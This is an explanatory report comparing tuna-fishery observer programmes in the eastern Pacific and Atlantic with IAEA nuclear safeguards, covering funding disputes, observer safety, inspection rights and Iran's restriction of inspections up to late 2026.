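Shipowners pay most of the cost through an annual fee based on the size of the ship's hold. The fee was $14.95 per cubic metre from 2006 until 2025 and rose to $16.47 in 2026. At the new rate, a ship with a hold of 1,200 cubic metres pays $19,764 a year. The owner does not choose the observer or pay the observer directly, and the fee does not depend on how many violations the observer reports. National programmes receive part of the money, in proportion to the trips they cover.

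The $1.52 increase paid for an extra $10 a day for observers, whose pay had last gone up in 2014. Some owners pay late. In June 2026 nine ships together owed $295,237, and one Ecuadorian ship had not paid its fees for 2021 to 2023.

The tuna commission pays 30 per cent of the cost of the international observer programme, and the dolphin agreement pays the rest. This split dates from 1977, when 30 per cent was the lowest coverage that would give statistically reliable data. In effect, the commission pays for the sample it would need for its science, and the dolphin agreement pays for observing the additional trips that its rules require.

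In March 2025 the members of the dolphin agreement decided that the agreement and the tuna commission should share the cost equally. But some commission members do not belong to the agreement, and they would have to pay part of the difference. When the secretariat presented a budget based on an equal split, the European Union and the Asian fishing members objected that one body could not decide what another would pay.

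Both sides set out their case at a joint meeting in January 2026, summarised in IATTC's *Report of the 1st Consultative Meeting Between the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2026). The secretariat had estimated that observers spent 56 per cent of their time on work for the tuna commission. It also reported that 58 per cent of all sets between 2010 and 2024 were made around floating objects that attract fish. Those sets do not involve dolphins, and all the data from them go to the tuna commission. El Salvador argued that each body should pay according to how much of the information it used. Guatemala thought that the tuna commission should not keep unrestricted access to the data if it refused a balanced division.

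The United States, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union replied that only the dolphin agreement requires an observer on every trip, and that this requirement makes the programme expensive. The American delegation added that filling in the tuna commission's forms costs nothing extra because the observer is already on board. In this view, countries outside the dolphin agreement should not pay for a rule they never accepted.

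The secretariat's figures show who benefits from an observer's day, while the American argument is about which rule requires the observer to be on the ship. Although 56 per cent of the work is for the tuna commission, that share does not settle what the commission should pay, because it would otherwise have paid for far fewer days. However, the commission relies on complete data for stock assessments and enforcement, so it gets more than the 30 per cent sample it pays for.

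Venezuela also said that a reorganisation in 2022 had moved costs from the tuna commission to the dolphin agreement. The accounts partly support this. From 2021 to 2022, the headquarters staff costs charged to the observer programme, which the two bodies share, fell from $894,350 to $631,467, while those borne by the dolphin agreement alone rose from $383,293 to $727,742. Spending on the observer programme was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, so the observers did not cause the strain on the budget.

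The financial emergency also looked less severe by the summer. In January the commission's director warned that the dolphin agreement's money would run out after 2026. By August the secretariat expected about $1.37 million to be left at the end of the year, partly because a dolphin research project needed less money than planned. In the meantime, the two bodies had tried to arrange a second joint meeting but could not agree on when to hold it.

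The budget the secretariat presented to the members in Lisbon in August 2026 still used the 70/30 division and projected a shortfall of $110,364 for 2027. An equal division would move another $584,722 to the tuna commission and turn the shortfall into a surplus of $474,358.

### Hiring the observers through a contractor

The secretariat of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) hires a contractor to recruit and place observers for its regional programmes, instead of running field offices of this kind. One programme covers the transfer of catches between ships at sea. Another covers bluefin tuna, which purse seiners in the Mediterranean catch alive and tow in cages to farms for fattening.

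The bluefin observers have leverage that the dolphin observers lack. Each transfer of live fish needs a declaration, which the observer signs only if the operator's account matches his own observations, including a video of the fish moving between cages. Vessel owners and farm operators fund the programme through an account held by the secretariat, so they do not pay the observers directly.

In the eastern Pacific, too, a contractor supplies observers for the carrier ships that collect frozen tuna from longliners. A longliner fishes with a main line that can stretch for many kilometres and carries thousands of baited hooks. It may stay at sea for months because a carrier takes its catch to port. Every carrier that collects tuna from longliners must have an observer on board. The contractor for 2026 to 2028 is a consortium led by the Marine Resources Assessment Group (MRAG), a fisheries consultancy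 (IATTC, 2026).

The governments whose longliners use the service pay for it by an agreed formula. China's two instalments for 2026 come to $684,589 of the $900,000 total. MRAG charges $450 for each day an observer spends at sea, and $380 a day after the first 1,800 days in a year.

Observers hired through a contractor still depend on states in practice. In 2026 the flag state of a carrier called the *Futagami* ordered it to stop work and anchor at a port in China because of alleged infractions. The observer had no visa to land, so he stayed on board 81 days longer than planned, at a cost of $36,450. The commission's finance committee afterwards asked the secretariat to report such incidents at once, so that the governments paying for the programme could decide whether to cover the cost. The request, recorded in IATTC's *CAF Recommendations* (2026), suggests that nobody had settled beforehand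 who was responsible.

### Longliners, small ships and cameras

An observer on a carrier sees the fish that a longliner hands over, but not the fishing itself or the sharks, turtles and seabirds that the crew threw back weeks earlier. That takes an observer on the longliner, and the tuna commission requires only 5 per cent coverage. Each government arranges and pays for its own observers. Small purse seiners have even less coverage. Global Tuna Alliance, a group of retailers and tuna suppliers, said before the commission's 2025 meeting that these vessels carried virtually no observers.

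With coverage this low, a crew can behave well on the one trip in twenty that has an observer and do as it likes on the others. The observed trips may also be unrepresentative if governments or companies choose the ships that are easiest to put an observer on. Scientists can correct for some of this bias when they know how the ships were selected, but they can't reconstruct events that no one saw.

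Observer coverage is lower on longliners partly because they are numerous, have little spare room and make very long voyages, so full coverage would be expensive. Purse seiner owners also faced concerns about dolphins and the possible loss of an important market, and longline fleets have never faced the same commercial threat.

In January 2026 members disagreed even about estimating the cost of more coverage. Guatemala and Nicaragua wanted the secretariat to estimate the cost of putting observers on all large longliners. Japan preferred to study only the existing 5 per cent and said full coverage was not in force. Japan then agreed to a study of both levels, provided it also covered small purse seiners and small longliners. Guatemala threatened to withdraw its consent to all the other requests for information if members rejected its own.

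Cameras are the obvious alternative to human observers. An electronic monitoring system films the deck, records the ship's position and often uses sensors to detect when the crew is hauling the gear. Someone on land then reviews all or part of the footage. Using cameras avoids the need for a bunk and a visa, and the risk that the crew will befriend or frighten the observer. But a camera records only what is in front of the lens, someone can cover or unplug it, and it can't be used to take tissue samples or search closed rooms. The footage is also useless unless someone has time to review it.

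In 2026 the tuna commission kept its 5 per cent minimum for human observers on longliners and allowed cameras to supplement it, according to ISSF, a foundation that works with the tuna industry on sustainable fishing. Staff will assess the first camera data in 2027, and the members are due to reconsider the minimum in 2029. Until then cameras are optional, and even a government that installs them on every longliner must still meet the 5 per cent minimum. The finance committee also recommended trials of cameras on ships that transfer catches at sea.

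Members of the dolphin agreement have been slower to change how its observers work. In October 2025 a consultant proposed replacing the observers' paper forms with tablets that would check entries automatically and send alerts in real time. The members thought this was premature because the secretariat had not yet assessed what the programme needed.

### Safety, pay and independence

Observer schemes can be judged by their coverage and by how well they protect observers, some of whom have not returned from sea. *An evaluation of Regional Fisheries Management Organization at-sea compliance monitoring and observer programs* (Ewell et al., 2020) includes safeguards for observers in its comparison of 17 regional fisheries bodies.

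Keith Davis, an experienced American observer, disappeared in September 2015 from the *Victoria 168*, a Panamanian-flagged carrier, while monitoring transfers of tuna in the Pacific west of Peru. Nobody found his body. American investigators took part in the inquiry, but Panama had jurisdiction because the ship flew its flag, and the case ended without charges. In March 2020 Eritara Aati Kaierua, an observer from Kiribati, died aboard the Taiwanese purse seiner *Win Far No. 636*. Police first treated his death as a killing after an autopsy found a head injury. They later attributed it to natural causes, a conclusion his family disputed.

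Both cases show how difficult it is to find out whether a crew killed an observer, and neither proves that one did. The witnesses are the crew, the ship may be days from port, and the authority in charge is often the flag state, whose rules the observer was there to check.

In a proposal published as IATTC's *Resolution on Improving Observer Safety at Sea* (2017), the United States pointed out that the dolphin programme had no requirements for observers' safety equipment. A year later the members agreed that every observer should carry a two-way satellite communicator and a waterproof emergency beacon. The secretariat distributed the communicators in 2020, and in 2025 observers had safety devices on all 1,050 trips.

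A private communicator lets an observer report a threat without asking the captain for the radio, though help may still be far away. This matters for the quality of his work as well as his safety, because an observer who can't call for help has good reason to avoid a quarrel. The communicators reached the end of their planned five-year life in 2025. The secretariat recommended at least $26,000 to begin replacing them in 2026, but left this amount out of its projected equipment spending for 2027.

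Pay is modest for work with these risks. The 2027 budget projects $1.7 million in pay, benefits and insurance for the commission's observers over about 22,000 days at sea, or roughly $77 a day. The $450 that MRAG charges on the carriers includes the company's own costs, so it doesn't show what its observers earn. Low wages make bribes more tempting and good people harder to keep. They also leave observers with little money to draw on if a shipowner sues them or a port detains them.

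An observer's employer also affects independence. An observer who depends on a national programme for his next trip may hesitate to embarrass the national fleet. A contractor's observer may worry about the company's next contract, although the company could also lose that contract if it were caught hiding violations. The commission's own observers have fewer ties to the fleets, but the governments whose ships they report on must agree to their budget.

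None of this shows how often observers distort their reports. To measure that, researchers would need records that the observers did not write, such as camera footage from the same trips. The panel's concern in August 2025 was partly about the quality of the reports. Its members were having trouble judging cases from the written accounts, so it asked for training to help observers describe what they saw more objectively.

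## Nuclear safeguards: what IAEA inspectors may see, and who lets them in

The IAEA calls its checks on nuclear material safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept them on all its nuclear material, under its own agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The stated objective of safeguards is to detect in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb, and to deter states from trying. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025).

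### From declaration to conclusion

A state's first report lists all its nuclear material and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state then reports changes monthly. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so uranium in a mine or an ore-processing plant doesn't count yet. Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the type that can sustain a chain reaction.

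The IAEA also needs to know how each plant works. The state has to supply design information before a new plant receives any nuclear material, and inspectors may visit to check that the building matches its description. A state that considers a drawing too sensitive to send to Vienna can have the IAEA study it in the country instead. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into zones where it can measure all nuclear material entering and leaving, and to choose "strategic points" for measuring and observing. During routine inspections, inspectors may see only these points and the plant's records.

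For each zone, the operator keeps accounts and periodically takes stock. The IAEA then looks at the difference between the books and the stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

For example, a zone that starts with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg should contain 510 kg. If the operator finds 508.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be wrong, so the IAEA has to give the limits of accuracy along with the missing amount. Power stations are fairly easy to check because inspectors can count fuel assemblies. A plant that handles powders and liquids has to weigh and sample them. If it processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 50 kg, enough for several bombs, even if nobody has stolen anything.

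Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness. Once inspectors measure a container's contents and seal it, they need only check the seal on their next visit. An older IAEA paper on safeguards also lists devices that monitor movement, radiation and power. But the IAEA can install its own equipment and attach seals only if the state has agreed to this in the subsidiary arrangements, a detailed annex to each agreement.

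Inspectors may examine the operator's records and nuclear material and test its measuring instruments. The standard agreement limits routine inspections of a reactor to 50 inspector-days a year, each of up to eight hours. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the limit is at least 450 inspector-days a year. Above that, it rises with the square root of the amount of material, so four times as much material doubles the limit.

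The IAEA may make no more than one routine inspection a year of holdings of up to five "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 4 per cent counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms.

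Inspectors have to visit often enough to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the state can use it. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within one month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA then tells the state its conclusions. If it cannot verify that nothing was diverted, its Board of Governors, made up of some of the member states, may report this to all members and to the UN Security Council.

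### How many items to check

Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so the standard agreement permits random sampling. It does not fix the size of the sample, but a simple rule follows from probability theory. Suppose a store holds N items, d of them may be false, and the inspectors accept a chance b of missing the fraud. The number they need to check is

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

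If inspectors choose n of the N items at random, the chance that they miss any given false item is 1 − n/N. The chance that they miss all d false items is about (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the rule. The exact chance is a little lower, because if one false item is not in the sample, the n sampled items must come from the remaining N − 1, which makes each of the other false items more likely to be chosen. The rule therefore slightly overestimates how many items inspectors need to check.

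Suppose 200 containers hold equal amounts of material and a state would have to empty ten of them to get enough for a bomb. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten empty containers, they need to check roughly 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 200 × 0.259 = 51.8 containers. They round this up to 52, which makes the exact chance of missing all ten about 4.5 per cent.

If a single container held enough for a bomb, d would be 1 and the inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200. Sampling therefore saves less time when each item holds more of the material needed for a bomb. The calculation also assumes that an inspector who checks a false item will recognise it. A state could take a little from every container instead of emptying ten, and a quick radiation reading might not show the difference. Inspectors therefore need to measure some items precisely as well as check many quickly.

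### The programme Iraq hid

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement, and the IAEA inspected the facilities that Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had also built undeclared nuclear facilities as part of a secret weapons programme. Sampling and accounting at the declared plants could not have revealed the undeclared ones.

The IAEA already had some formal power to look beyond what a state declared. The standard agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. It also allows a special inspection if the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate. But the IAEA first has to consult the state, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state objects, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, but the IAEA still has to know which place to ask about.

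An IAEA account acknowledges that safeguards focused mainly on what states declared until reforms prompted by Iraq and later events in North Korea. The reform effort was called Programme 93+2, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). The IAEA could introduce some of the new measures under existing agreements, but others needed new consent from each state. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for the measures that needed consent.

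### What the Additional Protocol opened

A state that brings an Additional Protocol into force must declare much more than its safeguards agreement alone requires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the declarations cover research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. A government building a secret enrichment plant would therefore have to hide its workshops and purchases as well as the plant itself.

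The protocol also gives inspectors a new kind of visit, called complementary access. The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) goes through the American protocol article by article. That protocol follows the model except for added national security clauses, so it is a good guide to the ordinary rules.

| | Standard agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Strategic points and records, for routine inspections | Any place on a nuclear site; mines, waste and closed plants; related factories and laboratories; other places the IAEA names, for environmental samples |
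| Notice | 24 hours for plutonium and uranium enriched above 5 per cent; otherwise a week; some visits unannounced | 24 hours; 2 hours, or less in exceptional cases, for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Sampling | Samples of declared nuclear material | Also environmental samples, such as dust; sampling across a wide area only after the Board approves the method |
| Accepting an inspector | The state has to say yes, within 30 days | Silence for three months counts as yes |
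| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within a month of the request, for repeated entry over at least a year |

The two-hour rule is probably the most useful change for inspectors in the field. A team on site for a routine inspection can ask, at two hours' notice, to see another building there that the host did not expect to open. In that time the host can lock a cupboard or move some papers, but can hardly take apart a production line and clean away the dust. A day's notice gives the host more time, though traces of nuclear material can be hard to remove completely.

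These rights have limits. The IAEA may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If a state is unable to give access to a factory, a research laboratory or a place it never declared, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way. A state can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety rules or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. Inspectors may visit only during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

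At the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol in force. The James Martin Center counted eight states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun negotiating one by October 2024, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. Some governments consider the ordinary agreement sufficient and the protocol a burden. Egypt has refused to accept one until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the region agrees to become free of nuclear weapons.

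The protocol affects what the IAEA can conclude about a state. For 2024, the IAEA reported conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old version of a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the IAEA's announcement, breaks down the results for the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. A protocol therefore gives the IAEA a chance to answer the question that Iraq raised, but doing so can take years.

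A state can lose the broader conclusion because of war. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, noted that in 2025 the IAEA was again unable to reach that conclusion for Ukraine.

### Who may come in

All this access depends on the state first accepting the people who will use it. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA "shall secure the consent of the State to the designation of Agency inspectors". The IAEA's Director General sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state rejects a candidate, or later withdraws its acceptance, "the Agency shall propose to the State an alternative designation or designations".

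The agreement does not require the state to give a reason for refusing an inspector. Its only check on abuse is that the Director General can refer "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The Board then has to decide when a series of individually lawful refusals has become obstruction. A state that rejects a few experienced inspectors a year and accepts their replacements can stay well below that threshold. An earlier set of IAEA rules for inspectors contained nearly the same procedure, including the 30-day period.

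Under the protocol, a government can no longer delay an inspector's designation by not replying. After the Director General notifies it that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the government can still refuse, and it has three months to object instead of the 30 days in the standard agreement. If it doesn't object in that time, the designation takes effect. The multiple-entry visa removes another cause of delay, because a state could hardly receive inspectors at 24 hours' notice if it had to issue a new visa for every visit.

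### Rights that inspectors still lack

Goldschmidt (2008), who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, reviewed the protocol's gaps in *IAEA Safeguards*, drawing mostly on the agency's experience in Iran. Neither the standard agreement nor the protocol explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview people, so a host state can decide whom they meet and have officials sit in. Neither explicitly obliges a state to hand over original documents, which can contain evidence that a copy lacks, such as handwriting or the age of the paper. The protocol also sets no deadline for answering the IAEA's questions.

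Inspectors face even tighter limits at a place the state has never declared. At first, they may only take environmental samples. As Goldschmidt reads the protocol, they may not even look around until laboratory results, which take months, have failed to settle the matter. The samples might not reveal work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb. The IAEA has sometimes asked for a voluntary "visit" instead of using its legal right, because its staff could look around during a visit.

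The IAEA's founding statute gives inspectors much broader access than safeguards agreements do: "access at all times to all places and data and to any person", as far as their task requires. Goldschmidt argues that a safeguards agreement cannot override the statute. A reluctant state will reply that it accepted only the narrower wording of its own agreement, and Goldschmidt says that in practice the secretariat has not felt able to insist on the broader right.

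He proposed a temporary protocol for states that the IAEA had already found in breach. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, record interviews and use their own transport, and a state would have to justify rejecting an inspector. The Security Council would promise in advance to impose these terms whenever the IAEA asked. This was meant to stop a state from counting on a friendly permanent member to protect it. But the Council would still have to pass a separate resolution for each offender, and a permanent member could veto it, though the earlier promise would make the veto more embarrassing.

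### How the United States guards itself

The United States has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept safeguards. In 1967 it offered to open its civilian plants to inspection. Germany and Japan, among others, feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors escaped them. The State Department considers the offer critical to their joining the treaty. The United States later accepted a protocol for a similar reason, and it took effect in January 2009.

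The American protocol lets the United States keep inspectors away from any activity with "direct national security significance", an exclusion that states without nuclear weapons cannot claim. The United States alone decides what qualifies. The State Department announced in advance that it would use the exclusion to prevent environmental sampling at current and former nuclear weapons sites. Where the government admits inspectors, it can still use managed access and, in exceptional cases, let only individual members of the team into certain areas.

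Congress added further protection in a December 2006 law. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors "at all times" during visits under the protocol. No national of a country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of international terrorism may enter the United States to inspect. At least every five years, the President must also have officials assess whether sites open to inspection are still protecting national security information.

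Under the U.S. Code's *Complementary Access* section, a site's owner or operator may also generally withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a search warrant, normally without the owner taking part in the hearing. Separate rules apply to visits at very short notice. Another section bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the protocol itself requires access.

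Some of these rules are similar to what other states may already do. Every state with a standard agreement may send representatives along with the inspectors, provided they do not cause delay, and American law makes this mandatory. A government that distrusts a certain nationality can refuse those inspectors one at a time. The national security exclusion is different, because a state under suspicion could use it to close the building that inspectors wanted to see. It does little harm in the American case, since the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and the inspections there were never meant to show that it has none. Their stated purpose is to help the IAEA develop techniques for use in other countries, and to show those countries that the United States accepts some of the same inconvenience.

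According to the James Martin Center, the British and French protocols have no national security exemption, but they apply only to activities linked to states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China supply information about such activities, but their protocols give inspectors no physical access.

### Who pays for an inspection

Member states finance the IAEA mainly through compulsory dues, called assessed contributions. For inspections in a member state, the standard agreement makes each side pay for its own duties. The IAEA covers its inspectors, while the state covers its accounting system and the people who escort the team. The IAEA always pays for extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. It also reimburses unusual expenses that it asked the state or a company to incur, but only if it agreed to beforehand. A non-member state with a safeguards agreement must repay the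 IAEA's costs in full.

A plant operator therefore pays no fee for the inspector, unlike the owner of a tuna ship in the eastern Pacific, and cannot withhold payment after an unwelcome report. Inspections still take up the operator's staff time and interrupt work, which is one reason the agreement requires the IAEA to keep them to the minimum it needs.

Governments can also give voluntary support beyond their dues. Several have national support programmes for safeguards, which supplied experts to help write IAEA (2014), a guide for states and plant operators on hosting inspectors. The IAEA cannot plan on this support as it can on dues, because a donor is free to stop.

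In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That averages a little more than two per location, though the standard agreement calls for the IAEA to concentrate on the material closest to weapons use. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, expected the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

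Member states have not always paid the IAEA on time. AllMind, a website that publishes machine-written news summaries, put overdue assessed contributions at roughly €135 million in late 2025 and warned that the shortfall could endanger operations and payroll. The IAEA's own accounts would be a more reliable source for the exact sum. By paying late, member states can weaken inspections everywhere without refusing entry to any inspectors.

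## Iran and North Korea: when a state stops admitting inspectors

Iran received 432 IAEA inspections in 2019, or 22 per cent of the world total, according to an Iranian statement quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. In the three months before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said it would return to full inspections when conditions allowed.

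### What the 2015 deal opened

According to a United Nations summary, Iran accepted limits and monitoring in July 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and in January 2016 it began applying an Additional Protocol without ratifying it.

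The deal gave inspectors more powers than the protocol did. They could track uranium from the ore-processing plants onwards and monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal also set deadlines for settling disputes over access to undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection that the other five wanted.

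The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and it cut back inspections in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Cameras in the centrifuge workshops continued recording for a while, but Iran kept the footage. In June 2022, after the board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA could then no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was building. Inspectors still had access to the declared enrichment plants, where they measured a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

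### Refused sites and refused inspectors

In early 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two sites that Iran had never declared. Iran refused, saying that the request relied on fabricated Israeli intelligence and that agreeing would set a bad precedent. The IAEA did not ask to visit a third site because Iran had cleaned and levelled it in 2003 and 2004, so a visit would have shown nothing. In June 2020 the IAEA's board voted 26 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to open the two sites.

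The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, went to Tehran in August, and by the end of September inspectors had taken samples at both places. Iran called the access voluntary. In return, the IAEA said it had no further requests to visit undeclared places. Pressure and negotiation had opened the sites, but only after months of delay, which could have been long enough to remove evidence.

Inspectors found traces of man-made uranium at several undeclared sites in Iran. The IAEA asked where the material had come from and where it was now, but Iran never gave an answer the agency found technically credible. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003.

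In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment specialists. Grossi called the step disproportionate and unprecedented, but the safeguards agreement allowed it. Inspections continued with other staff, who presumably knew the plants less well.

### From the non-compliance finding to the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time in 20 years. The finding concerned the unexplained uranium traces, and the board did not say that Iran had diverted any declared material.

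Iran told the IAEA the same day about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attack later in the 12-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. The bombing had stopped the inspections, but Iran decided not to resume them in full once the bombing ended.

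On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo to restart inspections. The text is secret, but World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying it covered all facilities and required reports on the bombed ones, including the nuclear material there. Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November (IAEA, 2025). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) states that IAEA staff had visited Iran only once since the strikes, but that count leaves out these inspections.

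The bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an IAEA report of 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo arrangement and had already declared it void. When the IAEA board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding information and access, Iran formally terminated the arrangement. The resolution gave Iran a reason to end it, but the IAEA lost little because Iran had not been implementing it.

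### The war of 2026 and the referral

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after the IAEA circulated a report urging Iran to open all its nuclear sites. On 10 June, hours after new American airstrikes, the IAEA's board demanded complete information about Iran's enriched uranium. About a week later, the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement to end the war, but fighting resumed within weeks. Grossi had read the agreement as requiring access for inspectors, while Iran had said that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

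The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September. Under the agency's statute, the board should report a finding of non-compliance to the Council, but the Western states had waited 15 months to give diplomacy a chance.

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
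| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Demanded information and access |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Demanded a full account of the enriched uranium |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Referred Iran to the Security Council |

Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in the first vote and Niger in the other three. In both 2026 votes, one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

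Iran had threatened to retaliate for the referral, but it let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was helping to bring in equipment to check the plant's spent fuel before it is moved to a new store, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Bushehr is undamaged and runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so inspectors can learn almost nothing there about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

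### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That stock contained about 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6). The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

In June 2026, the IAEA told its members that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). Newspapers often give the figure above as Iran's present stock, but the agency cannot confirm it. It also could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but no inspector has been there to check. It is supposed to verify such material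 every month, and by November 2026 it had been unable to do so for 17 months.

The agency knows even less about the new plant at Isfahan. It admitted in its November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Inspectors returning to Iran would first have to establish what the bombing had destroyed. Suppose they found 399 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The missing 41.9 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb. Iran could say that the strikes had scattered it or buried it under rubble, and inspectors might have no way to disprove this. Before the war, they could have investigated a shortfall by comparing the stock with recent measurements and checking their seals.

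None of this proves that Iran has diverted uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) treats the inability to verify the material as a failure of control, not as evidence that someone took it.

### Iran's reasons and the replies

The ambassador to the IAEA from Tehran put Iran's legal case to the board on the day of the referral. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that safe access to bombed facilities was "materially impossible" while attacks and threats continued, and pointed out that the IAEA had stopped work first for the same reason. He cited the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on obligations that become impossible to perform and on fundamental changes of circumstances. In his view, the attackers had caused the loss of knowledge about the uranium, and the board was punishing the victim.

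Iran also fears that what inspectors learn will help its enemies choose targets. It has asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Days before the referral, President Trump threatened to strike a fortified mountain site near Natanz. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* also reports Iran's complaint that Israel attacked within hours of the board's finding in June 2025.

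The timing does not show that anyone used inspection data to plan the strikes. Israel and the United States have their own intelligence, and the locations of the Natanz and Fordow plants had been public for years. But the IAEA's main question is where Iran's uranium is, and anyone who wanted to bomb the uranium would need to know that too. Iran can't answer fully without some risk that the answer will leak.

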